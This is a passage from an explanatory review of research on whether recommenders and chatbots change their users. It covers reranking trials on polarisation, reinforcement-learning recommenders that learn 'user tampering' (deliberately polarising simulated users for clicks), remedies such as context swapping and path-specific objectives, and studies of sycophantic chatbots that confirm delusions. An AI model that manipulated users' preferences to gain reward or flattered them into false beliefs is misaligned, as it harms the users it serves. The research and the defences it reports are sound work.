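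The statistical evidence for the overall effect is moderate. The team registered ten main outcomes in advance, and the change in polarisation would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing that many. All five estimates point in the same direction, but they share a control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Many participants also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, just over half kept it for a week and completed a survey, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the rankers and the control group.

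The rankers had no significant effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. Even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

### Comparing the experiments

| Study | Platform | Change | Duration | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram | Algorithmic to chronological feed | 3 months | Attitudes and polarisation | Not significant |
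| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | One-third less content from like-minded sources | 3 months | Eight attitudes, including affective polarisation | Not significant |
| Liu and colleagues | Site resembling YouTube | Balanced or slanted recommendations | Short-term | Policy opinions | Little effect |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Policy and news attitudes | 0.12 SD more conservative |
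| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | Policy and news attitudes | Not significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm switched on or off | 7 weeks | Affective polarisation and partisanship | Not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 91% fewer hostile posts | 1 week | Warmth towards the other party | +2.1 degrees |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 23% more hostile posts | 1 week | Warmth towards the other party | −2.5 degrees |
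| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X | Five new rankers | Up to 6 months | Affective polarisation | −0.027 SD |

The positive and null results conflict less than they seem to. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources ruled out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the average effect of the five rankers was less than 0.03 standard deviations.

The tone of political content may also matter more than which side it comes from. When Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content on Facebook by a third, uncivil content fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. On X, hostile posts made up about 10.6% of participants' feeds before Piccardi and colleagues removed most of them. Their participants also saw far more politics than the typical Facebook user, partly because the study excluded people whose feeds contained little of it.

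These experiments give little support to the strongest claim about polarisation, that a feed and its user push each other to ever greater extremes. None of them shows an effect that keeps growing. The closest result to a feedback loop is the change in which accounts users followed on X, but seven weeks was too short to show whether this continues or levels off.

### Reranking as a remedy

A chronological feed seems to be a weak remedy. Switching to one did not reverse the opinion shift on X, and on Facebook and Instagram it exposed people to more untrustworthy content. Reranking can target hostile posts directly, including those from accounts people already follow.

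The main objection is that the benefits are small. Even the most effective of the five rankers reduced affective polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarisation shifted feeling thermometer ratings by 5.4 degrees on average. They reply that most of those attempts were one-off exercises whose effects may not last, whereas a platform could apply a new ranking to all its users indefinitely.

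The effect could also be larger if a platform adopted the change itself. The browser extensions worked only on computers, so participants still saw the normal ranking on their phones. A platform-wide change might also give politicians and journalists less reason to write hostile posts. But they could instead learn to write equally divisive posts that score well with the new ranker, which could make the effect smaller than expected.

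Reranking does not seem to reduce engagement much. The five rankers together reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. The overall change was about 2% of the time participants spent on the three platforms, and was not significant at the 5% level. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. In their data, hostile posts received no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts received more than non-political ones. A platform that demoted only hostile posts would therefore probably lose less engagement than one that demoted all political posts.

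Across the five rankers, participants reported slightly worse experiences on social media, such as fewer meaningful connections or more content that affected them badly. Two of the rankers, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, accounted for most of this. Stray and colleagues suspect that people disliked negative news and posts that contradicted their expectations, or missed the posts that the rankers had removed. Moving constructive posts up and hostile ones down seems to be the best compromise, because it reduced polarisation about as much as adding news did without significantly worsening people's experience.

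Someone also has to decide which posts count as hostile. A post that accurately warns of a politician's plan to ignore an election result could make readers distrust the politician's party, and a classifier might demote it along with baseless attacks. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift political attitudes raises serious ethical questions, and say they aim to make conflict constructive instead of eliminating it. Letting users choose a ranker and see what it demotes could reduce the problem. But the people most hostile to the other party might be the least likely to choose one that demotes hostile posts, so a voluntary ranker could have less effect than the experiments suggest.

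A platform would have to run its own trial to find out what reranking would do at scale. It could rerank the feeds of whole networks of users, on phones as well as computers, and compare those networks with others that kept the old ranking. The trial could also measure whether politicians and other prominent users began to write differently, which no browser extension can test.

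## Can a recommender learn to change its users, and can that be prevented?

X's published ranking method scores each post separately by adding up the user's predicted responses to it. A recommender that ranks this way can change its users, but only as a side effect of showing them what they are likely to respond to now. If engineers reward a recommender for engagement over a longer period, it can get more reward by changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this user tampering and show in a simulation that a standard algorithm can learn to do it.

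### Recommendation over many steps

Engineers often model the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions in which each one affects the situation for the next. In a news app, its parts would be:

| Part | Meaning in a news app |
|---|---|
| State | The record of what the app has recommended to the user and what the user clicked on |
| Action | The article the app recommends next |
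| Transition function | The probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action |
| Reward | 1 for a click, 0 otherwise |
| Discount factor, γ | How much a later click counts compared with a click now |

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

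r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

If γ is 0, only the next click counts. If γ is 0.999, the value Kasirzadeh and Evans used, a click 30 steps later counts 97% as much as a click now.

### The path through hidden preferences

The state records only behaviour. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because his friends were in the photos. The app has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The next click therefore depends on the user's hidden preferences, θ, which are not part of the state. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences" to include opinions and beliefs. What a user reads may change θ.

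They represent these relationships in a causal influence diagram, which uses arrows to show which variables affect which. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, explain how to read from such a diagram which variables an agent could have an incentive to control. In the version Kasirzadeh and Evans use, the test is whether a chain of arrows leads from a decision to a reward through that variable. Their diagram contains two kinds of chain:

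recommendation → next state → reward

recommendation → hidden preferences → later state → later reward

Designers want the recommender to get clicks by picking good articles (the upper chain). It can also get later clicks by changing what the user likes (the lower chain).

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing the user's hidden preferences. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences.

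User tampering is therefore a narrower concept than a second-order effect. Ana's growing taste for prank clips is a second-order effect even if the site always showed her the clip she was most likely to click on. The site would be tampering only if it chose different clips because her tastes could change.

Tampering with the user also differs from reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with how its own reward is calculated. Several remedies for reward tampering require that the hidden quantity not affect the state. A recommender can't meet this condition, because its state consists of clicks, which depend on the user's hidden preferences.

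### When does tampering pay?

Suppose Leo is left-wing. He clicks on left-wing posts with a probability of 0.40 and on right-wing posts with a probability of 0.10. One right-wing post annoys him enough to raise his probability of clicking on left-wing posts to 0.44.

Showing him the right-wing post reduces the recommender's expected clicks by 0.30 now and increases them by 0.04 in every later step. The post therefore increases total expected clicks only if at least eight steps remain after it, since seven steps add 0.28 and eight add 0.32. A recommender that maximises only immediate expected clicks never shows it, because 0.10 is less than 0.40.

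With discounting, the later gains add up to 0.04γ / (1 − γ) over an unlimited future, which exceeds 0.30 only if γ is above about 0.88. If Leo reacted less strongly, and the post raised his probability of clicking by only 0.004, it would take at least 76 later steps for the gains to exceed 0.30, even without discounting.

The gains can be large when the effect accumulates. Suppose each right-wing post raises Leo's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth, up to a ceiling of 0.75. Over 30 steps, showing him only left-wing posts yields an expected 12 clicks. The best plan, seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones, yields about 18.

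### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether an algorithm would find such a plan by itself. They used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Each simulated user received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. There were five types of user: strong left, moderate left, centrist, moderate right and strong right. The strong left type started with the same click probabilities as Leo.

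A post from the opposing side made a partisan user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. The recommender had only the number of posts shown from each source and the number of clicks, with no information about this rule or anyone's preferences.

With left-wing users, the trained recommender mostly tried out centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the 30 steps. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing posts, despite their low click rate. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the users now clicked on more often. It did the same with right-wing users, but with left and right swapped. Centrists did not react to opposing posts, and the recommender showed them the posts they already liked. The same three phases appeared with partisan users whose click probabilities had not occurred in training.

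The main weakness is that Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising reaction into the simulation. They based it on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, although experimental results on this conflict. Including the reaction made the result close to inevitable, because tampering was then part of the best policy, and they had chosen this form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy. The simulation therefore shows that click counts are enough for a recommender to learn tampering if users react this way, but not that real people do.

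Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the recommender with a simple alternative, which recommended at random for ten steps and then recommended only the source with the highest click rate. The alternative earned a similar number of clicks, which they take as a sign that safer policies can compete. But roughly a third of its random posts came from the opposing side, so it also polarised partisan users, though by accident. To find out how much engagement a safe policy would lose, they would have needed to test one that did not polarise anyone.

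Newer simulations replace hand-written reactions with language models that play the users. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, based the profiles of 25,000 simulated shoppers on real Amazon purchase histories. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper picked one item from a list, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the choices. They measured whether recommendations became narrower, but did not test for tampering. They found less narrowing with recommenders that generate a code for the next item than with traditional ones that score items individually.

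This method still relies on an assumption about how people react, but the assumption now comes from a language model. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), a similar study of opinions, acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how closely such simulations match human behaviour.

### Can short-sighted training go wrong?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that training recommenders to look only one step ahead, the solution Leo's example suggests, is harder than it sounds.

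Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable. It could do the latter by driving away people with unusual tastes or by changing the tastes of those who stay. Such shifts aren't always bad. A collision warning system that works well will change its own data by preventing crashes.

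Krueger and his co-authors distinguish between having an incentive and learning to act on it. An algorithm has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward stays the same.

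To find out when this happens, they designed two simple "unit tests". In one, an algorithm predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The right prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict in the next round. The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
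|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. An agent with γ = 0 should therefore defect. Cooperating counts as failing the test because the agent gives up reward now for reward later, as a recommender would by showing Leo right-wing posts.

Ordinary short-sighted algorithms almost always passed. Many failed under population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Selection therefore favours cooperators, although no agent is trained to look ahead. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

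Even short-sighted Q-learning without this selection failed in three of five runs, in which the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous move, so its estimates mostly compared cooperating after cooperating (worth 0) with defecting after defecting (worth −0.5). In effect, the algorithm credited the current move with a benefit that came from the previous one.

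Krueger and his co-authors then simulated a news recommender. In this simulation, users became more interested in any topic they were shown, and those who liked their recommendations returned more often. Users' interests were therefore certain to change somewhat, even without population-based training. That training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%.

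A company might create a similar effect without population-based training. If its engineers repeatedly test versions of a short-sighted recommender and keep whichever has the highest engagement after a month, they are also selecting for long-run engagement. This selection would be much weaker, because people can test only a limited number of versions. Krueger and his co-authors did not study it.

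### Do deployed recommenders look ahead?

Pinterest, a platform for saving and sharing images, has described in unusual detail how it tries to keep users coming back (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*). This goal, called retention, is hard to reward directly because the result arrives late and could be due to any of many earlier recommendations.

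They therefore looked for early signs of it in people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week and then used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. A lot of shallow browsing was a poor predictor of this change, but saving images and exploring related ones in depth were among the best. They then trained the recommender to predict such behaviour later in the session or day, and added these predictions to its ranking score. They also lowered the score of images that users were likely to open and abandon almost immediately.

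In tests lasting three to four weeks, the reward for deeper sessions increased the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. Pinterest now uses such rewards in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

The engineers also chose versions based on their longer-run results. Their first penalty for abandoned images improved overall results on the home feed, but when they measured for longer, they found that retention was declining among less frequent users. They replaced it with a version that set a different time threshold for these users, and the decline disappeared.

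Another of Pinterest's rewards favours engagement with images unlike the user's established interests. It slightly increased the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content. The users may have developed new tastes, or the recommender may have found tastes they already had. Existing tastes can stay undiscovered because, as Luo explains, a recommender that rarely shows a topic collects little evidence about whether the user likes it, and so continues to show it rarely.

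Other companies have also begun to optimise for more than the next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to use reinforcement learning. But full reinforcement learning remains difficult on large platforms. *RecoMind* (2025), which presents a method for increasing engagement over a whole session, describes the switch from conventional training as costly and risky. Wang and colleagues avoided the switch by training their model to predict observed behaviour.

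Deployed recommenders thus take future behaviour into account, but those described here are rewarded for what users do within a session or a day. That could be long enough for tampering if users reacted as strongly as Leo does. It is probably too short if tastes change over months, although selection between versions could extend the effective horizon to several weeks. None of these companies' studies tested whether a recommender had learned to change its users' preferences.

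### Would a shorter horizon help?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) identifies three effects of shortening the period over which a system maximises reward. A shorter period rules out forms of influence that take many steps and leaves less time for influence to increase reward, but it also stops the system from taking the long-term downsides of influence into account.

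In one example, a recommender can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video earns a reward of −100 because Bob dislikes it, but afterwards he values each one at 100. Converting him produces a net gain only from the third step, so a shorter planning horizon protects him.

Clickbait, by contrast, gets a click now but gradually destroys the user's trust, so a recommender that optimises for the short term uses it and one that optimises for the long term may not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon removes every incentive to influence users.

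### Context swapping

Krueger and his co-authors propose a remedy that keeps training focused on immediate results. Engineers train several recommenders in parallel, each with its own group of users. After every step, each recommender moves on to the next group. If one gives up clicks now to make its users easier to please, the next recommender gets the benefit, so the selection process doesn't favour the one that gave up the clicks.

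In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was small populations with very frequent replacement, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the simulated news recommender.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran that simulation and found a likely reason. Swapping slowed learning at first, so users' interests changed less. But training on many groups eventually made the recommenders more accurate. An accurate recommender shows users their favourite topics more consistently, and in this simulation that strengthened their interest. By the end, interests had changed more than they did without swapping. Farquhar and his co-authors add that each recommender eventually returns to the same group, so swapping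 weakens the incentive without removing it.

Context swapping also assumes that the groups don't influence one another, which would be hard to arrange on a social network.

### Penalising unsafe shifts

Context swapping targets the incentive and ignores how much users actually change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating the change before a platform deploys a new recommender:

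1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it infers their preferences and how these develop.
2. Use the model to simulate how preferences would develop under the new recommender.
3. Compare the result with a "safe shift", a development of preferences that the designers consider unlikely to be harmful.
4. Retrain the recommender with a penalty for departing from the safe shift.

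They use two safe shifts. In one, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, preferences develop as they would under random recommendations, which approximates having no recommender.

The value of an item to a user with preferences u is r(u). The penalised recommender maximises the sum, over all steps, of:

r(u_now) + ν_1 r(u_start) + ν_2 r(u_random)

All three terms measure the same item's value, but under different preferences: the user's current ones, the original ones, and those the user would have had with a random feed. The weights ν_1 and ν_2 set the strength of the penalty. A recommender that gives Bob conspiracy videos would score well on the first term once he had come to like them, but badly on the other two.

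Carroll and his co-authors tested the method on simulated users. The table shows the average total value of the items that users chose over an interaction, judged by each set of preferences:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Preferences with a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
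| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by driving users towards a narrow set of preferences. The items it led them to choose had negative value by their original standards. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, users' preferences changed in ways much closer to both safe shifts.

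The paper describes the loss of engagement as slight, but 5.28 is 30% below 7.49. A company that already used a long-horizon recommender would probably resist such a loss. The loss is only about 8% when compared with the short-sighted recommender, which is closer to common practice.

These figures come from training directly on the simulated users, whose preferences the researchers knew. The penalised recommender did almost as well when they trained it on their learned model instead. But the model estimated the value of the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's items at 2.05 by the standard of a random feed, when the true value was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so it could help a platform choose between the two, but it would not reliably measure how much either changes its users.

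Real users would be harder to model, because the method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and nobody can observe real preferences to check the results. As in the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, the researchers designed the users so that manipulation would be rewarded. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, so the recommender could do better by steering people towards those preferences.

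The choice of a safe shift causes further problems. Someone who discovers jazz through good recommendations has moved away from what a random feed would have produced, so the method penalises a change that the person may welcome. Whether or not drift without a recommender is a good moral standard, a platform can at least partly measure it by giving some users a random feed, as in Kalra's experiment. But her users had received personalised posts before, so their behaviour does not show how tastes develop without any personalisation.

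### Removing the path through preferences

Farquhar and his co-authors instead leave preferences out of the recommender's calculation of what it can gain. They call part of the environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and manipulating it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method, a path-specific objective, counts only the rewards that reach the agent by paths that don't pass through the delicate part.

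The designers first decide which variables are delicate and draw a causal diagram. They then predict how those variables would develop under some default behaviour. Finally, they train the agent as if the variables would follow that prediction whatever the agent did.

For Leo, the calculation would hold his probability of clicking on left-wing posts at 0.40. Showing him a right-wing post would then lose 0.30 clicks and bring no later gain, however many steps remained. The recommender could still plan far ahead in other ways, for example by giving him such good recommendations that he returns more often. It could also adapt if his views changed for some other reason.

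The paper illustrates this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts, while a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route for a reward of 10, whereas an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route for a reward of 1. The path-specific agent takes the short route only if the person happens to fall in anyway.

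Farquhar and his co-authors also applied the method to the simulated news recommender. When choosing which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if users' interests had followed a default course, such as staying the same. Users' interests then changed less than with ordinary training, accuracy was about the same, and training took less than 15% longer.

Interests still changed, because users in this simulation always became more interested in what they saw. Even random recommendations had some effect. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate variables are also "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and his co-authors suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people encounter influences from many directions. The small effects in most experiments on polarisation partly support this. There is less reason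 to assume that habits are stable, because use seems to strengthen them.

The method is also hard to apply in practice, because designers need a correct causal diagram and some way of measuring beliefs or preferences. For effects that extend beyond one step, designers can't determine from experiments alone how much reward flows through each path, so they have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

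### Indifference or a penalty?

A path-specific objective makes a recommender indifferent to changes in its users, whereas the penalty proposed in 2022 gives it an incentive to limit them. Krueger and his co-authors often prefer indifference, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. But an indifferent recommender can still push people in a consistent direction by accident. Indifference therefore seems better suited to preventing strategies that look deliberate, such as the one used on Leo, and a penalty to preventing the feedback loop behind Ana's prank clips, which can arise without such a strategy.

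Neither solves the problem of which preferences should count when a person changes. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, including satisfying users' current preferences, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed without the system. Each objective either rewarded some undesirable influence or was too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if every version of the user, before and after any change, considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. Chatbots trained on user approval face the same problem.

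### Can users protect themselves?

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) studies a remedy that doesn't depend on the platform. In its mathematical model, a user's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the current opinions of the people around them and, if they click, the recommended content. "Reactive" users click less often each time they find their opinion has moved too far from where it started.

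If a user has no social network, their own current opinion takes the place of other people's. Suppose the user's original opinion is 0, the recommended content is always at 1, and the weights are 0.4 for the original opinion, 0.3 for the current one and 0.3 for the content. The user's opinion ends up at 0.43 if they always click, and returns to 0 if they stop clicking.

Reactive users in the model therefore drift less than those who keep clicking at the same rate. But they miss content they would have enjoyed, so the strategy suits only people who care enough about keeping their original opinion. It works less well in a social network, because friends who keep clicking can pass on the recommender's influence. It also requires users to remember their original opinion and see the change as unwelcome, but someone whose opinion has drifted may think the new one is right.

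## Do chatbots change their users in the same way?

Ana's video site can only show her prank clips that already exist. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its own replies, so it can fit each one to what she has just said. Many chatbots also store details from earlier conversations and use them in later ones.

Recommenders are usually rewarded for clicks or viewing time, while chatbots are rewarded largely for approval. Developers collect people's judgements of a language model's replies, train a "preference model" to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward when they train the language model further. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these judgements capture what people like in the short term. Developers are also increasingly interested in training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to *On Targeted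 Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

Memory seems to make chatbots more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users whether or not they are right. *PersistBench* (2026) tested five models on 200 prompts, with and without stored memories about the user. All five were substantially less sycophantic without the memories, but still gave sycophantic replies about 30% of the time. It is less clear that memory changes users. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day Google DeepMind study of 992 people, several changes in how participants dealt with the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation.

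### A month with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (set personal topics, set non-personal topics or a free choice).

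Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) and problematic use (excessive, compulsive use with negative consequences). The table gives regression coefficients for three of these outcomes. A negative coefficient means a lower score.

| Outcome | Neutral voice instead of text | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal topics instead of free choice | More time per day |
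|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

The researchers assigned the mode and topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so the figures for time are correlations. People who talked for longer were also less sociable by the end, but some may have talked more because they grew lonelier during the month. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start, which does not account for loneliness that developed later.

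The differences between conditions were small and are adjusted for time spent using the chatbot. Participants used the voice versions for longer than the text version (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4), so if longer use does harm, the overall advantage of voice is smaller than it appears in the table. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they could not rule out other causes, such as holidays or the season.

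A longer study has the same difficulty with cause and effect. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because users had less contact with other people. But *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people turned to AI companions because they were lonely, and continued use then seemed to deepen their isolation. If loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other, it is hard to tell from a survey how much of the loneliness comes from the chatbot.

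### Wanting more, liking less

Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person may want something more while enjoying it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether friendly chatbots can have this effect.

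Researchers altered a language model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At higher settings, it joked more, expressed simulated emotions and showed more interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, and each person talked to their version for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this difference grew. At the end, they were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. In a separate trial, a single conversation had no significant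 effect on this interest a month later.

This is the most direct evidence that a chatbot's manner can change what people want. It is causal because the researchers randomised how friendly the chatbot was. However, sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of the rise may be an ordinary reaction to that loss. The trial also measured only people's intentions to seek companionship, not whether they did so.

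About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health or social life.

A pattern in people's ratings falls far short of the loss of control and impairment that a diagnosis of addiction requires. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that a review of 12 studies found no convincing evidence of a distinct behavioural addiction to chatbots or robots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion. Some people do form strong bonds, though. Boles (2026), in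 *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality.

### Two weeks without AI

Taking chatbots away from people who already use them avoids some of the problems of surveys. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants.

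The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. Most participants used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks, so the chatbot had probably not been directly replacing a friend. Some said that during the break they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked AI.

This is causal evidence that ordinary chatbot use slightly increases loneliness, at least among people willing to give it up for $40 a week. The benefit of stopping was unrelated to how much time people had spent with AI each day, which does not support the idea that heavy daily use is especially harmful. People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more. This is consistent with an effect that builds up slowly, but early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

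Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a final survey. The two-week group also reported using AI less than the one-day group, as the habit-stock model would predict. But among participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not significant.

### Sycophancy as a feedback loop

Suppose Ana thinks there is a 5% chance that a colleague is trying to get her fired. Whenever she tells a chatbot this, it agrees. If she assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when a suspicion is true as when it is false, each agreement doubles the odds in her mind. The odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 32 to 19, or 63%, after five agreements. After ten, her estimate is 98%.

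Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the chatbot is wrong. It would have agreed with her whether or not the plot was real, so its agreement gave her no information and she should still put the probability at 5%. The error resembles selection neglect, except that the chatbot writes the one-sided evidence instead of selecting it. As Ana grows more confident, she describes the plot in stronger terms and the chatbot agrees with those too, creating a positive feedback loop. If she had suspected the colleague of secretly protecting her, the same chatbot would have strengthened that belief instead.

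*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models this loop formally and concludes that it can mislead even a simulated user who follows the rules of probability. The paper also describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of talking to a chatbot, he came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, which collects such reports, has documented almost 300 cases. These cases suggest that severe delusions can develop during prolonged use, but they don't show how often this happens or how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

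Sharma and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. A language model rated each conversation and classed 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. It classed 0.048% as showing signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day in the severe category.

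The most common cause of potential distortion was sycophantic validation, and invention was rare. In most of the conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential, that potential grew as the user built on each confirmation, as it would in the feedback loop. But the researchers could only examine conversations separately, so they do not know what these users believed beforehand or whether the beliefs lasted. Some users may already have been delusional.

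The longest experiment on sycophancy found no such entrenchment. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it every other day for three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot ended up no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one. However, the chatbots kept no memory between conversations and the topics could vary, so any single belief had little chance to strengthen over time.

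The sycophantic chatbot made participants less satisfied with their social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent just as much time with others. They also became more inclined to seek advice from the chatbot relative to friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the fall in satisfaction to participants comparing the people in their lives with the chatbot, which made them feel almost as well understood. It is not yet known whether the effect outlasts the three weeks.

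In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month strengthened people's belief that AI is actually conscious by about 5 points out of 100. A single conversation had no significant effect. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious. The result may not extend to beliefs about politics or other people.

### Training on approval

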